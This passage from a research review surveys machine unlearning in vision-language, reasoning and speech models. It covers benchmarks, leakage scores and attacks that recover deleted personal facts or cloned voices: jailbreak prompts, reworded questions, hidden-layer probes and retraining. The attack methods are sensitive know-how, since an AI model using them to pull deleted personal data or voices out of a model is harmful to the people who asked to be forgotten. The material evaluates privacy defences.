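$$\max\big(0,\ m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token on the answer and $m = 1.5$. If the forgotten fact has a loss of 0.5 and the kept one 0.3, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.3. The penalty reaches zero once the gap is 1.5, at which point the model finds each word of the forgotten answer on average about a fifth as likely as each word of the kept one. With this term, gradient difference forgot far more and lost almost nothing on the kept facts or on MMBench.

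Guang and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten information with new photographs, reworded questions and jailbreak prompts. New photographs recovered the most in the complete task, which would fit with training having blocked particular views of a face. The attacks recovered little in the personalised task, but recovery is measured as a relative increase after the attack, so it could also be low because the method removed little to begin with.

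### Attacks on deleted facts

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether deleted facts could be recovered. They deleted one fact at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B with a small adapter, then tried seven attacks against six defences. The facts came from UnLOK-VQA, a set of 500 questions about pictures that need outside knowledge to answer, and were general knowledge rather than people's identities.

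Four of the attacks need access to the model's weights. Most of these translate the model's hidden layers into words and look for the deleted answer there. The other three only query the model with a new picture, a new wording or both. The hardest new pictures are generated from a description of the original. An attack succeeds if the answer is among 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues allow this many because an attacker may be able to check guesses, and could be the data's owner testing whether the deletion worked.

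The table gives success rates in percent for three of the defences:

| Defence | Hidden layers | New picture | New wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "I don't know" | 77.7 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Head projection | 3.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 |

Head projection trains the model until the answer no longer ranks among the top words at chosen hidden layers or in the output. It was clearly the strongest defence, although fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the hidden-layer attack's success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. When the model was taught to say "I don't know", the best hidden-layer attack still recovered 93% of the answers. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA resisted attacks better than the smaller version.

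*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (May 2026) uses three attacks to test 13 methods of making Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three public figures: Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne. One attack adds a clue to the question, such as "He is a veteran football coach". Another retrains the model on pictures of the forgotten people, with the original model's answers as labels. The third retrains it on other pictures.

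These are the percentages of test pictures for which the model still gave the right name, except in the last column, where it confirmed a name that the question supplied:

| Method | No attack | With a clue | Retrained on 1% of pictures | Retrained on 25% | Says yes to the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 89.7 | – | – | 98.0 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 76.7 |
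| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 88.7 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 96.7 | 4.0 |

RAZOR edits selected parts of the image encoder, and SLUG changes a single layer. HFRU, from the same team, trains the encoder with wrong labels and then rewards general descriptions that avoid the name.

Clues also helped the original model, by about 12 points, but they helped the RMU model by 33 and the SLUG model by 28. For SLUG and RAZOR, retraining on 1% of the pictures (about 12) undid nearly all the forgetting. The 25% column is weaker evidence of hidden memory because the retraining labels contain the names. Even a model that had never known Ferguson could learn his name from enough pictures, and there is no such model for comparison. After HFRU, retraining on 25% also cut recognition of the retained people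 from 99% to 47%, perhaps because the model had learned to answer with one of three names.

The yes-or-no column needs similar caution because the question always contains the correct name, so a model that always answers yes would appear to recognise everyone.

The last attack was meant to use related data, but the pictures came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches unrelated to the forgotten people. The paper concludes that this retraining doesn't bring back forgotten knowledge and mainly harms retained knowledge, but its full results don't entirely support this. After retraining on 200 pictures, a model that had been through an unlearning method called UNDIAL named the forgotten people in 27% of cases, up from 0.3%, and the retained people in 97%, up from 3%. UNDIAL had apparently stopped the model naming almost anyone, and a little unrelated training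 repaired much of that damage. Whether pictures of similar people would recover more is still untested.

### What a deletion request would require

Li et al., Ma et al. and Guang et al. all invoke the right to be forgotten, but they design for different requests. SIU stops the model from recognising a person's face but keeps the facts about them. In FIUBench, the model must forget the private facts linked to a face, and in PPU-Bench, the person chooses which facts it must forget. None of the three papers establishes what a regulator would accept.

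If Carmen only wants to stop strangers from identifying her from photographs, some of these methods nearly achieve that. Models unlearned with MMUnlearner or HFRU almost never named the three public figures, even when given a clue, though retraining on enough pictures undid the unlearning in both cases.

The results fall well short of removing a person's information however a user asks for it. SIU isn't designed to do this, and gradient difference failed in PPU-Bench's complete task because the model still gave the facts to anyone who typed a name. FIUBench wouldn't detect this failure because Ma and colleagues leave text-only questions to research on language models. Liu and colleagues found with UNLINK-VL that a model unlearned with text alone can still reveal the information when shown an image.

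PPU-Bench's selective task is closer to what a person might ask for, and gradient difference brought Qwen's accuracy close to chance by both routes. But the people are famous and the facts are on Wikipedia, so deleting those facts from a model hides little. Guang and colleagues also acknowledge that the preferences of language models playing celebrities can't replace those of real people.

FIUBench points to two practical problems for a company handling requests to forget individual people. The methods performed worst when the forget set was smallest, at 1% of the people, and a single request would cover even fewer. A company may also have kept a person's record but not the exact questions and answers used in training. When Ma and colleagues unlearned from descriptions based on such records, the membership score was 50.1, compared with 13.0 when they used the original questions and answers.

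None of these tests covers an ordinary person whose details a model picked up in pretraining. FIUBench uses planted private facts, and PPU-Bench and the May 2026 study cover only public figures.

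## Models that reason about images

A vision-language model that reasons before it answers can identify someone in a photograph and recall facts about her in its reasoning, even when unlearning has changed its final answer. In an example from the *Supplemental Material of Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model received a picture of Alexis Thatcher, an invented marine biologist who likes scuba diving, and a question about her background and hobby. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model named her in its reasoning trace, gave her profession and wrote that she graduated from the University of Tasmania. It then wrote that it couldn't confirm her hobby, and its final answer was "I cannot answer."

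The model declined to answer, but someone who had only her photograph would still learn her name, job and university from its output. Other methods failed differently on the same question. After gradient ascent, the trace was a string of digits and the answer was empty. After NPO, the model named her, mentioned her second hobby and answered "Scuba Diving".

### Adding traces to MLLMU-Bench

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced RMLLMU-Bench, which adds a reasoning trace to each question in MLLMU-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traces from the person's profile, the picture, the question and the correct answer. Each step had to cite a field of the profile or a region of the picture, use no outside knowledge and support the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the traces and returned faulty ones with a short explanation of the error. Human experts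 then reviewed the results.

The experimenters fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on all the data before unlearning. Neither was originally a reasoning model. As in R-TOFU, this training teaches a model to state personal facts in its reasoning trace. Before unlearning, the trace about Thatcher's hobby started from her work in marine biology and her home in Wellington, so the question exposed two other facts about her.

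The benchmark's leakage score combines two checks. A program searches the trace for the exact words of a forgotten fact, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the trace implies the fact in other words. If the forgotten fact is that someone lives in Japan, only the judge would catch "He lives in Tokyo". With $N$ traces in total, the score is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{exact}}}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{implied}}}{N}$$

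Suppose the program flags 40 traces out of 100, and the judge flags the same 40 plus 30 more. The score is then 55%, even though 70% of the traces leak. The true share of leaking traces lies between the score and twice the score, however much the two checks overlap.

The score for retained reasoning is the share of traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts in at least two of three votes. It accepts a trace that is coherent, supports the answer and makes no claim beyond the profile and picture. The questions are about people, so the score doesn't test mathematics or other general reasoning. It measures memory as well as reasoning, because a model that gets someone's job wrong will fail even if it reasons correctly from that mistake.

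### How the earlier methods did

These are the results for LLaVA when the forget set contained 5% of the people. The first two columns give multiple-choice accuracy, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Leakage score, forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 51.7 | 46.1 | 78.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.4 | 39.1 | 68.2 |
| Gradient difference | 43.6 | 40.5 | 67.6 |
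| KL minimisation | 46.8 | 38.8 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 45.6 | 42.6 | 69.8 |
| MMUnlearner | 46.8 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| MANU | 41.2 | 40.8 | 71.5 |
| R²MU | 47.2 | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| R-MUSE | 20.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 |

The gradient methods and the two image-model methods left most of the leakage in place. On Qwen, they also lowered the score for retained reasoning on every group of questions. R²MU, which disrupts the activations on reasoning traces, reduced leakage more than these methods but badly damaged reasoning. The model's traces often degenerated into repetitions of "wait" or "thinking".

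That collapse can't have affected every trace, since a leakage score of 51.2% means at least half of LLaVA's traces still revealed something. The team had also changed R²MU to suit image models, applying its trace-forgetting loss to the answer, the trace and the projector's output. Their description doesn't mention the mathematics term, and the original method destroyed reasoning in text models too when that term was missing.

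Some of the baseline results don't look like they came from separate experiments. After gradient ascent, Qwen's accuracies on the benchmark's four groups of people are 54.4%, 48.4%, 49.1% and 55.6%. Each is ten points above LLaVA's, to within rounding, as are Qwen's accuracies after KL minimisation and NPO. When 10% of the people are to be forgotten, LLaVA's scores before unlearning and after MANU match those in the MANU paper, which used the benchmark without traces. The leakage scores are new, but these matches make it hard to know which models the table describes.

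### How R-MUSE steers a model

The same team proposes R-MUSE, a method that requires no training. It uses activation steering, which changes the model's activations while the model is answering.

1. *Contrast refusing with recalling.* For each forget-set question, the program records the activations for a refusal and for the model's original output. It averages them over the trace and over the answer separately, then subtracts the original from the refusal. It standardises the two differences and adds them.
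2. *Find a direction.* The program collects these differences for all the questions and finds the direction along which they vary most. This is the steering direction $\mathbf{v}$, a vector of length 1, and each layer has its own.
3. *Find the reasoning subspace.* On retained questions, the program makes the same kind of comparison between a step-by-step solution and a one-sentence answer. It keeps enough directions to explain 80% of the variation. Multiplying an activation by the matrix $\mathbf{P}$ leaves only the part that lies in the subspace they span.
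4. *Decide whether to steer.* For a new question with activation $\mathbf{h}$, the program computes $\|\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}\|/\|\mathbf{h}\|$. It steers only if this is below 0.85.
5. *Remove the protected part.* The program takes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$ and deletes whatever falls in the reasoning subspace:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

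In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate be the reasoning subspace. Let $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, 0.6)$. The gate's value is $3/5 = 0.6$, so the program steers. The part of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ is $4.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88)$, and deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, 2.88)$. Adding this to $\mathbf{h}$ would give $(3, 6.88)$, with the reasoning coordinate unchanged. Without the deletion, the result would be $(6.84, 6.88)$.

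The final version of R-MUSE, however, uses only the vector's direction, here $(0, 1)$, and rotates the activation toward it instead of adding the vector. The rotation doesn't change the activation's length, and its angle depends on how far the activation is from typical refusals. In the example, $\mathbf{h}$ is 36.9° from $(0, 1)$. If the nearest refusal is 18.4° away, R-MUSE rotates $\mathbf{h}$ by 18.4° to about $(1.6, 4.7)$, and the reasoning coordinate falls from 3 to 1.6. The paper includes a proof that this rotation can never enlarge the reasoning part and usually shrinks it, so the protection is only partial.

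In the published formulas, standardising the differences in step 1 subtracts their average, which is the shift from recalling to refusing that all the questions share. This leaves only how the questions differ from one another, which seems a poor guide to making a model refuse. The code may differ from the formulas.

### What the ablations show

Without the reasoning subspace, R-MUSE damaged knowledge and reasoning it was meant to preserve. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 34.0% on retained people and from 60.8% to 37.0% on celebrities, and its score for retained reasoning also dropped. The full method kept both accuracies within half a percentage point of their original values. Accuracy on forgotten people was 36.0% without the subspace and 32.5% with it.

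This ablation removed both the projection and the gate, so the program steered on every question. The model then scored about the same on retained people as on forgotten ones, which suggests that removing the gate caused much of the damage. But the gate measures how far the activation lies in the reasoning subspace, not whether the question concerns the forget set, and it isn't clear why that measure would differ between a question about Thatcher and one about a retained person with a similar profile.

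According to the formula, raising the threshold should make the program steer on more questions, but the paper reports that thresholds of 0.95 and above stopped most of the steering in its tests and undid the forgetting. The gate in the experiments may have worked differently from the published one.

In another ablation, a steering direction built from answers alone evidently did little to reduce leakage in the reasoning trace. Qwen's leakage score was still 76.0%, compared with 82.4% before unlearning and 48.2% with the full method. When the experimenters used traces alone, leakage fell to 62.0%, but the model still answered 50.0% of the questions about forgotten people correctly.

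### Reruns by other teams

Two other teams have since tested R-MUSE, and their results disagree. Zhong, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, ran it on R1-Onevision-7B and Vision-R1-7B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, rebuilt it from the paper because no code was public. Both teams also had new traces written for existing benchmarks. These are the leakage scores on forgotten people, in percent, with 5% of the people to forget:

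| Tested by | Model | Before unlearning | R²MU | R-MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MUSE's designers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| R-MUSE's designers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.4 | 66.2 | 48.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | R1-Onevision-7B | 61.6 | 42.7 | 29.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Vision-R1-7B | 57.5 | 39.6 | 27.7 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.9 | 54.2 | 96.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.3 | 20.3 | 49.9 |

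Each team measured leakage in its own way, so only numbers in the same row can be compared. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, R-MUSE roughly halved leakage and lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy on retained people by less than a point. They were promoting a rival method and had no reason to overstate R-MUSE's results, so this is fairly good evidence that R-MUSE can work. However, their fluency scores for forgetting 10% of the people are identical for the two models in seven of eight rows, so some of their numbers may be copying errors.

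Li and colleagues' version had almost no effect. They say that they tuned every baseline extensively, but a method can fail because of how it was reimplemented. Their settings include a value of 0.50 for the reasoning subspace. If that is the gate threshold, the published formula would apply steering to fewer questions than at the original threshold of 0.85.

The results for R²MU vary just as widely. Li and colleagues found that the overlap between LLaVA's answers about retained people and the correct answers fell from 68.9% to 19.4%. On R1-Onevision, Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy on retained people fell only from 58.2% to 55.4%, and the reasoning traces were fluent. Li and colleagues trained R²MU at a learning rate of $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$, while R-MUSE's designers used $10^{-5}$ by default. Such choices probably explain part of the spread.

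Zhong and colleagues also claim that models trained by reinforcement learning leak much more than the ordinary models they come from. Their figures don't support this, because Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary model, had a leakage score of 62.2% before unlearning.

### Redirecting the trace

Both teams propose methods that intervene in the trace where a leak begins. LEMUR keeps a list of forbidden words for each person and tracks the probability the model assigns to them. It intervenes earlier when the model spreads probability over several next words, because Zhong and colleagues found that R1-Onevision does this just before it outputs a memorised fact. LEMUR then removes the forbidden words and feeds the model a blend of the remaining options, image markers and refusal phrases in place of the chosen word. This cut R1-Onevision's leakage from 61.6% to 11.3%. Like STaR, LEMUR needs a stored copy of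 the facts, and it must also identify the person in the photograph to pick the right list.

Visual-keyed counterfactual rebinding, a method from Li and colleagues, changes the model's weights. It lets the model write a reasoning trace, finds the first point where the trace includes an unsupported fact or one the model was meant to forget, and trains the model to prefer a harmless continuation from there, such as a description of the person's clothes. On LLaVA, leakage fell from 98.9% to 35.3%, but answer overlap for people the model was meant to remember also fell, from 68.9% to 59.4%.

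They also measured the share of traces that contain made-up claims, which the leakage score doesn't count. On LLaVA, gradient difference raised this share from 22% to 56%. In one printed example, models unlearned with several of the methods called the person in the picture by someone else's name.

Their most useful control replaces the person's picture with a picture of someone else or a blank image. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaked on 50.3% of questions with the right picture, 22.5% with someone else's and 15.5% with a blank one. Some of the measured leakage therefore doesn't depend on seeing the person, and may come from guesswork or clues in the question. After unlearning with their method, leakage with the right picture was 7.4%, lower than the original model's rate with a blank one. As with below-chance scores on multiple-choice questions, this suggests that the model has learned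 to avoid the facts. Neither R-MUSE's designers nor Zhong and colleagues report such a control.

### What stays in the weights

The R-MUSE paper says the method can "effectively remove sensitive information from the model logic". But R-MUSE and LEMUR, like STaR and REDaCT, leave the weights unchanged, so they don't protect a model that people can download. Li and colleagues change the weights, but they want the model to keep answering written questions about the same facts, so someone who already knows Thatcher's name could still ask it about her hobby.

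## Removing voices from speech models

A vision-language model has to learn a person's face to identify them, but a zero-shot speech synthesiser can copy a person's voice from about three seconds of audio without having been trained on that voice.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* that retraining a speech model without a person's recordings barely reduces its ability to copy their voice. They trained VoiceBox, a zero-shot synthesiser, on about 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers. A separate network turned each recording into a vector, and they measured the similarity of two voices as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Copies of the ten speakers had an average similarity to the real voices of 0.708 with the original model and 0.687 with the retrained one. Pairs of real recordings averaged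 0.66 when they came from the same person and 0.09 when they came from different people, so by this measure the retrained model still copied the ten voices almost perfectly.

Kim and colleagues therefore define forgetting by what the model can do. The model should say the requested words in a different voice when given a clip of a forgotten speaker, and copy everyone else's voice as before. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) call this goal capability erasure in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, because deleting training examples doesn't achieve it.

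To "forget" Carmen's voice in this way, the system still has to recognise it, because it must treat her clip differently from other people's. If she was never in the training data, the developer has to obtain a recording of her before the system can "forget" her.

### Training a model to answer in another voice

VoiceBox learns by filling gaps. Training hides part of a recording, and the model reconstructs it from the text and the surrounding sound, which teaches it to continue in the same voice. The model starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves it in small steps toward speech $x_1$. Leaving out a small constant, the training loss is

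$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,m \odot \big[(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(w_t,\ y,\ x_{\text{ctx}})\big]\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $w_t$ is a mixture of noise and speech, $v_\theta$ is the direction the model would move it, $y$ is the text with its timing, $x_{\text{ctx}}$ is the part of the recording the model can use, and $m$ selects the hidden part.

In ordinary training, $x_1$ and $x_{\text{ctx}}$ come from the same recording. To make the model unlearn Carmen's voice, a developer would ideally use her recording as $x_{\text{ctx}}$ and a recording of a stranger saying the same words at the same pace as $x_1$. Such matched recordings don't exist, so Kim and colleagues propose two workarounds.

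*Sample-guided unlearning* uses real recordings:

1. Take a recording of the forgotten speaker and one of a random retained speaker, each with its own text.
2. Join the two recordings end to end, and join their texts in the same way.
3. Hide the whole of the retained speaker's part.
4. Train the model to fill the gap with what the retained speaker really said.

The model learns to follow Carmen's voice with someone else's. VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the sound on both sides, but here it has the sound on only one side. Hiding a stretch in the middle of the joined recording could teach it unnatural jumps in tempo and rhythm.

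*Teacher-guided unlearning* generates the missing recordings:

1. Give the original model a text but no voice clip. The voice it produces depends on the starting noise, so it varies from one run to the next.
2. Use this speech, $\bar x$, as the target $x_1$.
3. Give the model being unlearned the same text and the forgotten speaker's recording, and train it to produce $\bar x$.

The target's timing now matches the text, and the model learns to respond to Carmen's clip as if it had received no clip. In both methods, about a fifth of the training examples come from forgotten speakers. The rest train the model to copy retained speakers in the usual way.

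These are the results for ten forgotten speakers. Word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output. The retained columns use speakers who were never in the training data, so they measure the general ability to copy a voice.

| Method | Similarity, retained | Similarity, forgotten | Word errors, retained | Word errors, forgotten | spk-ZRF, forgotten |
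|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.649 | 0.708 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.846 |
| Retrained without the speakers | 0.643 | 0.687 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.846 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.437 | 0.402 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 0.842 |
| KL divergence | 0.408 | 0.179 | 5.2 | 47.2 | 0.810 |
| Sample-guided | 0.523 | 0.194 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.866 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.631 | 0.169 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.871 |

Teacher-guided unlearning brought similarity to forgotten speakers down to the upper end of the normal range for two different people. On a scale from 1 to 5, 25 listeners rated the likeness to forgotten speakers at 4.44 for the original model and 1.28 after unlearning. They noticed a small loss of sound quality for forgotten speakers and almost none for retained ones.

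Kim and colleagues worry that protecting one person could also stop the model from copying others who sound like her. On clips from retained speakers who closely resembled a forgotten one, teacher-guided unlearning lowered similarity only from 0.637 to 0.622, while sample-guided unlearning lowered it to 0.411.

### Measuring randomness

Low similarity doesn't prove that a voice is safe. The KL method scored 0.179 because it produced noise, as its word error rate of 47% suggests. A model could also lower its similarity score by always raising Carmen's pitch, and anyone could lower the pitch again to get her voice back.

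Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a score called spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each test text, the unlearned model produces speech from the speaker's clip, and the original model produces speech from the text alone. The speaker-verification network turns both outputs into vectors, which a softmax function converts into probability distributions $p_i$ and $q_i$. Over $n$ texts,

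$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i,\ q_i)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are about as random as they would be without a clip.

The useful range of this score is narrow, since the original model scores 0.846 even while copying the forgotten speakers faithfully. More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure how much the unlearned model's outputs differ from one another. Suppose a voice were a single number, the original model's random voices were −1 or 1 with equal chance, and squared distance stood in for the divergence. An unlearned model that also chose −1 or 1 at random would have a squared distance of 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2. A model that always chose 0 would have a squared distance of 1 every time, so it would get the better score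 even though the score is meant to penalise a fixed voice.

A plot of the speaker vectors is better evidence. After either guided method, the outputs for eight forgotten speakers mixed together instead of clustering by speaker.

### TruS: steering without training

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) propose TruS, which steers activations during generation, as R-MUSE does in image models, and leaves the weights unchanged. They built it on F5-TTS, an open-source synthesiser that also turns noise into speech in steps.

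1. *Build an average.* The program runs clips from 30 retained speakers through the model and averages the activations at each layer and step. Call this average $\mathbf{P}$.
2. *Find the speaker's direction.* For a clip from someone who has opted out, the program records the activation $\mathbf{X}$ and computes $\mathbf{S} = (\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{P})/\|\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{P}\|$.
3. *Choose where to act.* It selects layers where $\mathbf{X}$ is not unusually similar to $\mathbf{P}$. Within each of these, it acts only at steps where the similarity is below that layer's average.
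4. *Steer.* It replaces the activation with

$$\mathbf{X}' = \mathbf{X} - 1.2\,(\mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{S})\,\mathbf{S}$$

A factor of 1 would remove the part of the activation that lies along $\mathbf{S}$. The factor of 1.2 overshoots slightly, so a component of 5 becomes −1.

Lee and colleagues also reran the two guided methods on F5-TTS. The ten forgotten speakers here were in its training data, and the hours are for two A6000 GPUs:

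| Method | Training hours | Similarity, retained | Similarity, forgotten | Word errors, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.678 | 0.657 | 3.36 |
| Sample-guided | 48 | 0.290 | 0.106 | 3.70 |
| Teacher-guided | 430 | 0.549 | 0.510 | 4.03 |
| TruS | 0 | 0.678 (not measured separately) | 0.477 | 3.25 |

TruS worked about as well on ten speakers who weren't in the training data. Similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, the same 27% drop as for speakers who were, though the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. On a set of emotional recordings, TruS barely changed the emotion in the speech. However, similarity there was only 0.217 before steering, so the model was already hardly copying those voices.

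TruS leaves much more of the voice intact than sample-guided unlearning does. Lee and colleagues used a different speaker-verification network from Kim and colleagues, so the earlier figures for real recordings can't be used to judge whether a voice with a score of 0.477 sounds like the same person. Lee and colleagues report no listening test, which could have answered this.

The retained score is also a best case. Lee and colleagues copied it from the original model because TruS acts only on people who have opted out, which assumes that the system can always identify the speaker in a clip. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested an automatic filter on another synthesiser, StyleTTS2, which replaced a clip with someone else's if it sounded too much like any of 15 forgotten speakers. Similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for forgotten speakers, but also from 0.89 to 0.68 for retained ones, so the filter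 must have replaced many clips from people who hadn't opted out.

Teacher-guided unlearning did far worse in this rerun than on VoiceBox, where it cut similarity from 0.708 to 0.169. Lee and colleagues started from the released code but had to adapt it to a different model, and they don't investigate why it did worse. Kim and colleagues' results also contradict Lee and colleagues' claim that the earlier methods can't handle people outside the training data. Teacher-guided unlearning lowered similarity from 0.678 to 0.186 for a speaker who wasn't in VoiceBox's training data.

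### Cost, scale and resistance to attack

TruS takes much less work when requests arrive one at a time, because it needs only one clip from each new person, while the guided methods need another round of training. The teacher-guided version probably takes more compute because the original model has to generate new speech for each forgotten example.

On VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning worked equally well with one, three or ten forgotten speakers. With sample-guided unlearning, similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.586 with one forgotten speaker to 0.523 with ten. Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted the teacher-guided method to StyleTTS2 and tested it with up to 100 speakers. They report that it suppressed up to 15 speakers effectively, and that voices from the training data were harder to suppress than new ones.

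When a model must forget many speakers, the substitute voice may also resemble someone else who asked to be forgotten. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measure this as each output's highest similarity to any other forgotten speaker, and they describe the problem as unsolved. Its severity is hard to judge on their scale because, even before unlearning, the model's copies of 15 speakers scored 0.90 for similarity to the clip being copied and 0.91 for similarity to the closest other speaker to be forgotten.

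Anyone who holds the model can run it without TruS. The guided methods change the weights, so an attacker has to do more work. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining their unlearned model on the forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity to those speakers' voices rose from 0.169 to 0.735, higher than in the original model, but the model mostly lost its ability to copy other people's voices. With one minute per speaker, similarity was 0.162.

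They argue that the 15-minute attack doesn't restore the original model, and that an attacker with so much audio could train any other synthesiser instead. This is true, but it doesn't help Carmen if the attacker only wants her voice. The one-minute result is more encouraging, although they tried only one amount of training, which badly damaged the model. Gentler training that mixed in other voices might recover more. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report testing disguised clips, in which an attacker shifts the pitch before uploading the clip and shifts it back afterwards.

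The original weights of F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 are already public, so an attacker may not need to undo the unlearning. Voice unlearning is most useful for a company that runs its synthesiser as a service or unlearns the voices before it first releases the weights.

### Models that understand speech

For models that classify or transcribe speech, a model retrained without the deleted recordings is again a sensible target for unlearning. If Carmen withdraws her recordings from a voice assistant's training data, the assistant should still recognize her speech as accurately as any stranger's.

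Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues (2025), in *Alexa, can you forget me?*, test this with UnSLU-BENCH, using models that classify the intent of spoken commands in English, Italian, German or French. They use eight methods to remove speakers who each have at least 100 recordings, then compare the resulting models with a retrained one. One test is a membership attack, an attempt to tell whether a recording was in the training data.

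They combine three quantities in a harmonic mean: how close the model's general accuracy is to the retrained model's, how much faster unlearning is than retraining, and how well the model forgets. When the attack score $A$ of the unlearned model lies between those of the original and retrained models, forgetting is

$$E = 1 - \left(\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}\right)^2$$

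Gradient ascent usually ranked first, largely because it is fast. On a version of the English dataset SLURP, with the model wav2vec 2.0, it lowered the attack score from 0.628 to 0.604, while the retrained model scored 0.506. This closes only a fifth of the gap, but the forgetting score is about 0.36 because of squaring. The model also classified the forgotten speakers' commands almost perfectly, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.986, compared with 0.711 after retraining. Gradient ascent still ranked first overall because it ran 1,748 times faster than retraining.

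Forgetting too much can also expose people. In one Italian experiment, a version of gradient ascent that also trained on retained data left the model able to classify almost nothing the forgotten speakers had said. The attack score rose from 0.632 to 0.932 because the model's failures on those speakers' recordings made them easy to pick out.

Longer training made unlearning harder. After 60 passes over SLURP, the same method left an attack score of 0.611, well above the retrained model's 0.506. After 11 passes, the method's score was 0.480 and the retrained model's was 0.492, but the model was also much less accurate.

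Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, removed five speakers from a speech recogniser built on HuBERT. Gradient ascent raised the word error rate on these speakers from 8.9% to 99.6%, while retraining raised it only to 11.1%. Gradient ascent also increased the membership attack's success score from 60.1% to 64.4%.

Their own method works on the model's sixth layer, where an attack could identify the forgotten speakers' recordings in the original model but did little better than chance in a retrained one. It groups the forgotten speakers' activations into clusters and pushes each recording away from the centre of its cluster, while training continues on the retained speakers. The word error rate on forgotten speakers was 9.6%, and the attack score was 52.6%, close to the retrained model's 52.7%. But the attack is a simple linear classifier, and a stronger one might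 still detect traces of the speakers.

Other work removes whole classes. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports accuracy below 1% on a removed class and above 91% on the rest, for two speech models. If the class is a speaker, near-zero accuracy is the right result, because a classifier retrained without that person's data would have no label for them. But low accuracy doesn't show that the hidden layers no longer encode the voice.

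Models that detect emotion or depression also train on sensitive recordings. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) updates a model using only the forget set, which would suit a company that no longer has the rest of its training data. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that divides the data among several models, so that a person's deletion request affects only the models trained on their data. It then merges the models by averaging their weights.

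### Language models that take audio input

Very little work covers unlearning in language models that answer spoken questions. Liu (2026) describes *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* as the first systematic study of the topic. It concerns facts that a model reveals when someone asks aloud, not the imitation of voices.

Liu trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 2,000 spoken questions about roughly 800 invented people. Half covered private matters such as phone numbers and salaries, and half covered harmless ones such as hobbies. The model still gave private answers when the same questions came in new synthetic voices, so its recall didn't depend on the speaker's voice.

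These are the results for the model that had memorised the most, in percent. For each method, the table shows the setting that brought private answers closest to 8% or 9%:

| Method | Private questions answered | Harmless questions answered | General audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Retrained without private data | 0.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
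| Task vectors | 8.5 | 50.4 | 61.5 |
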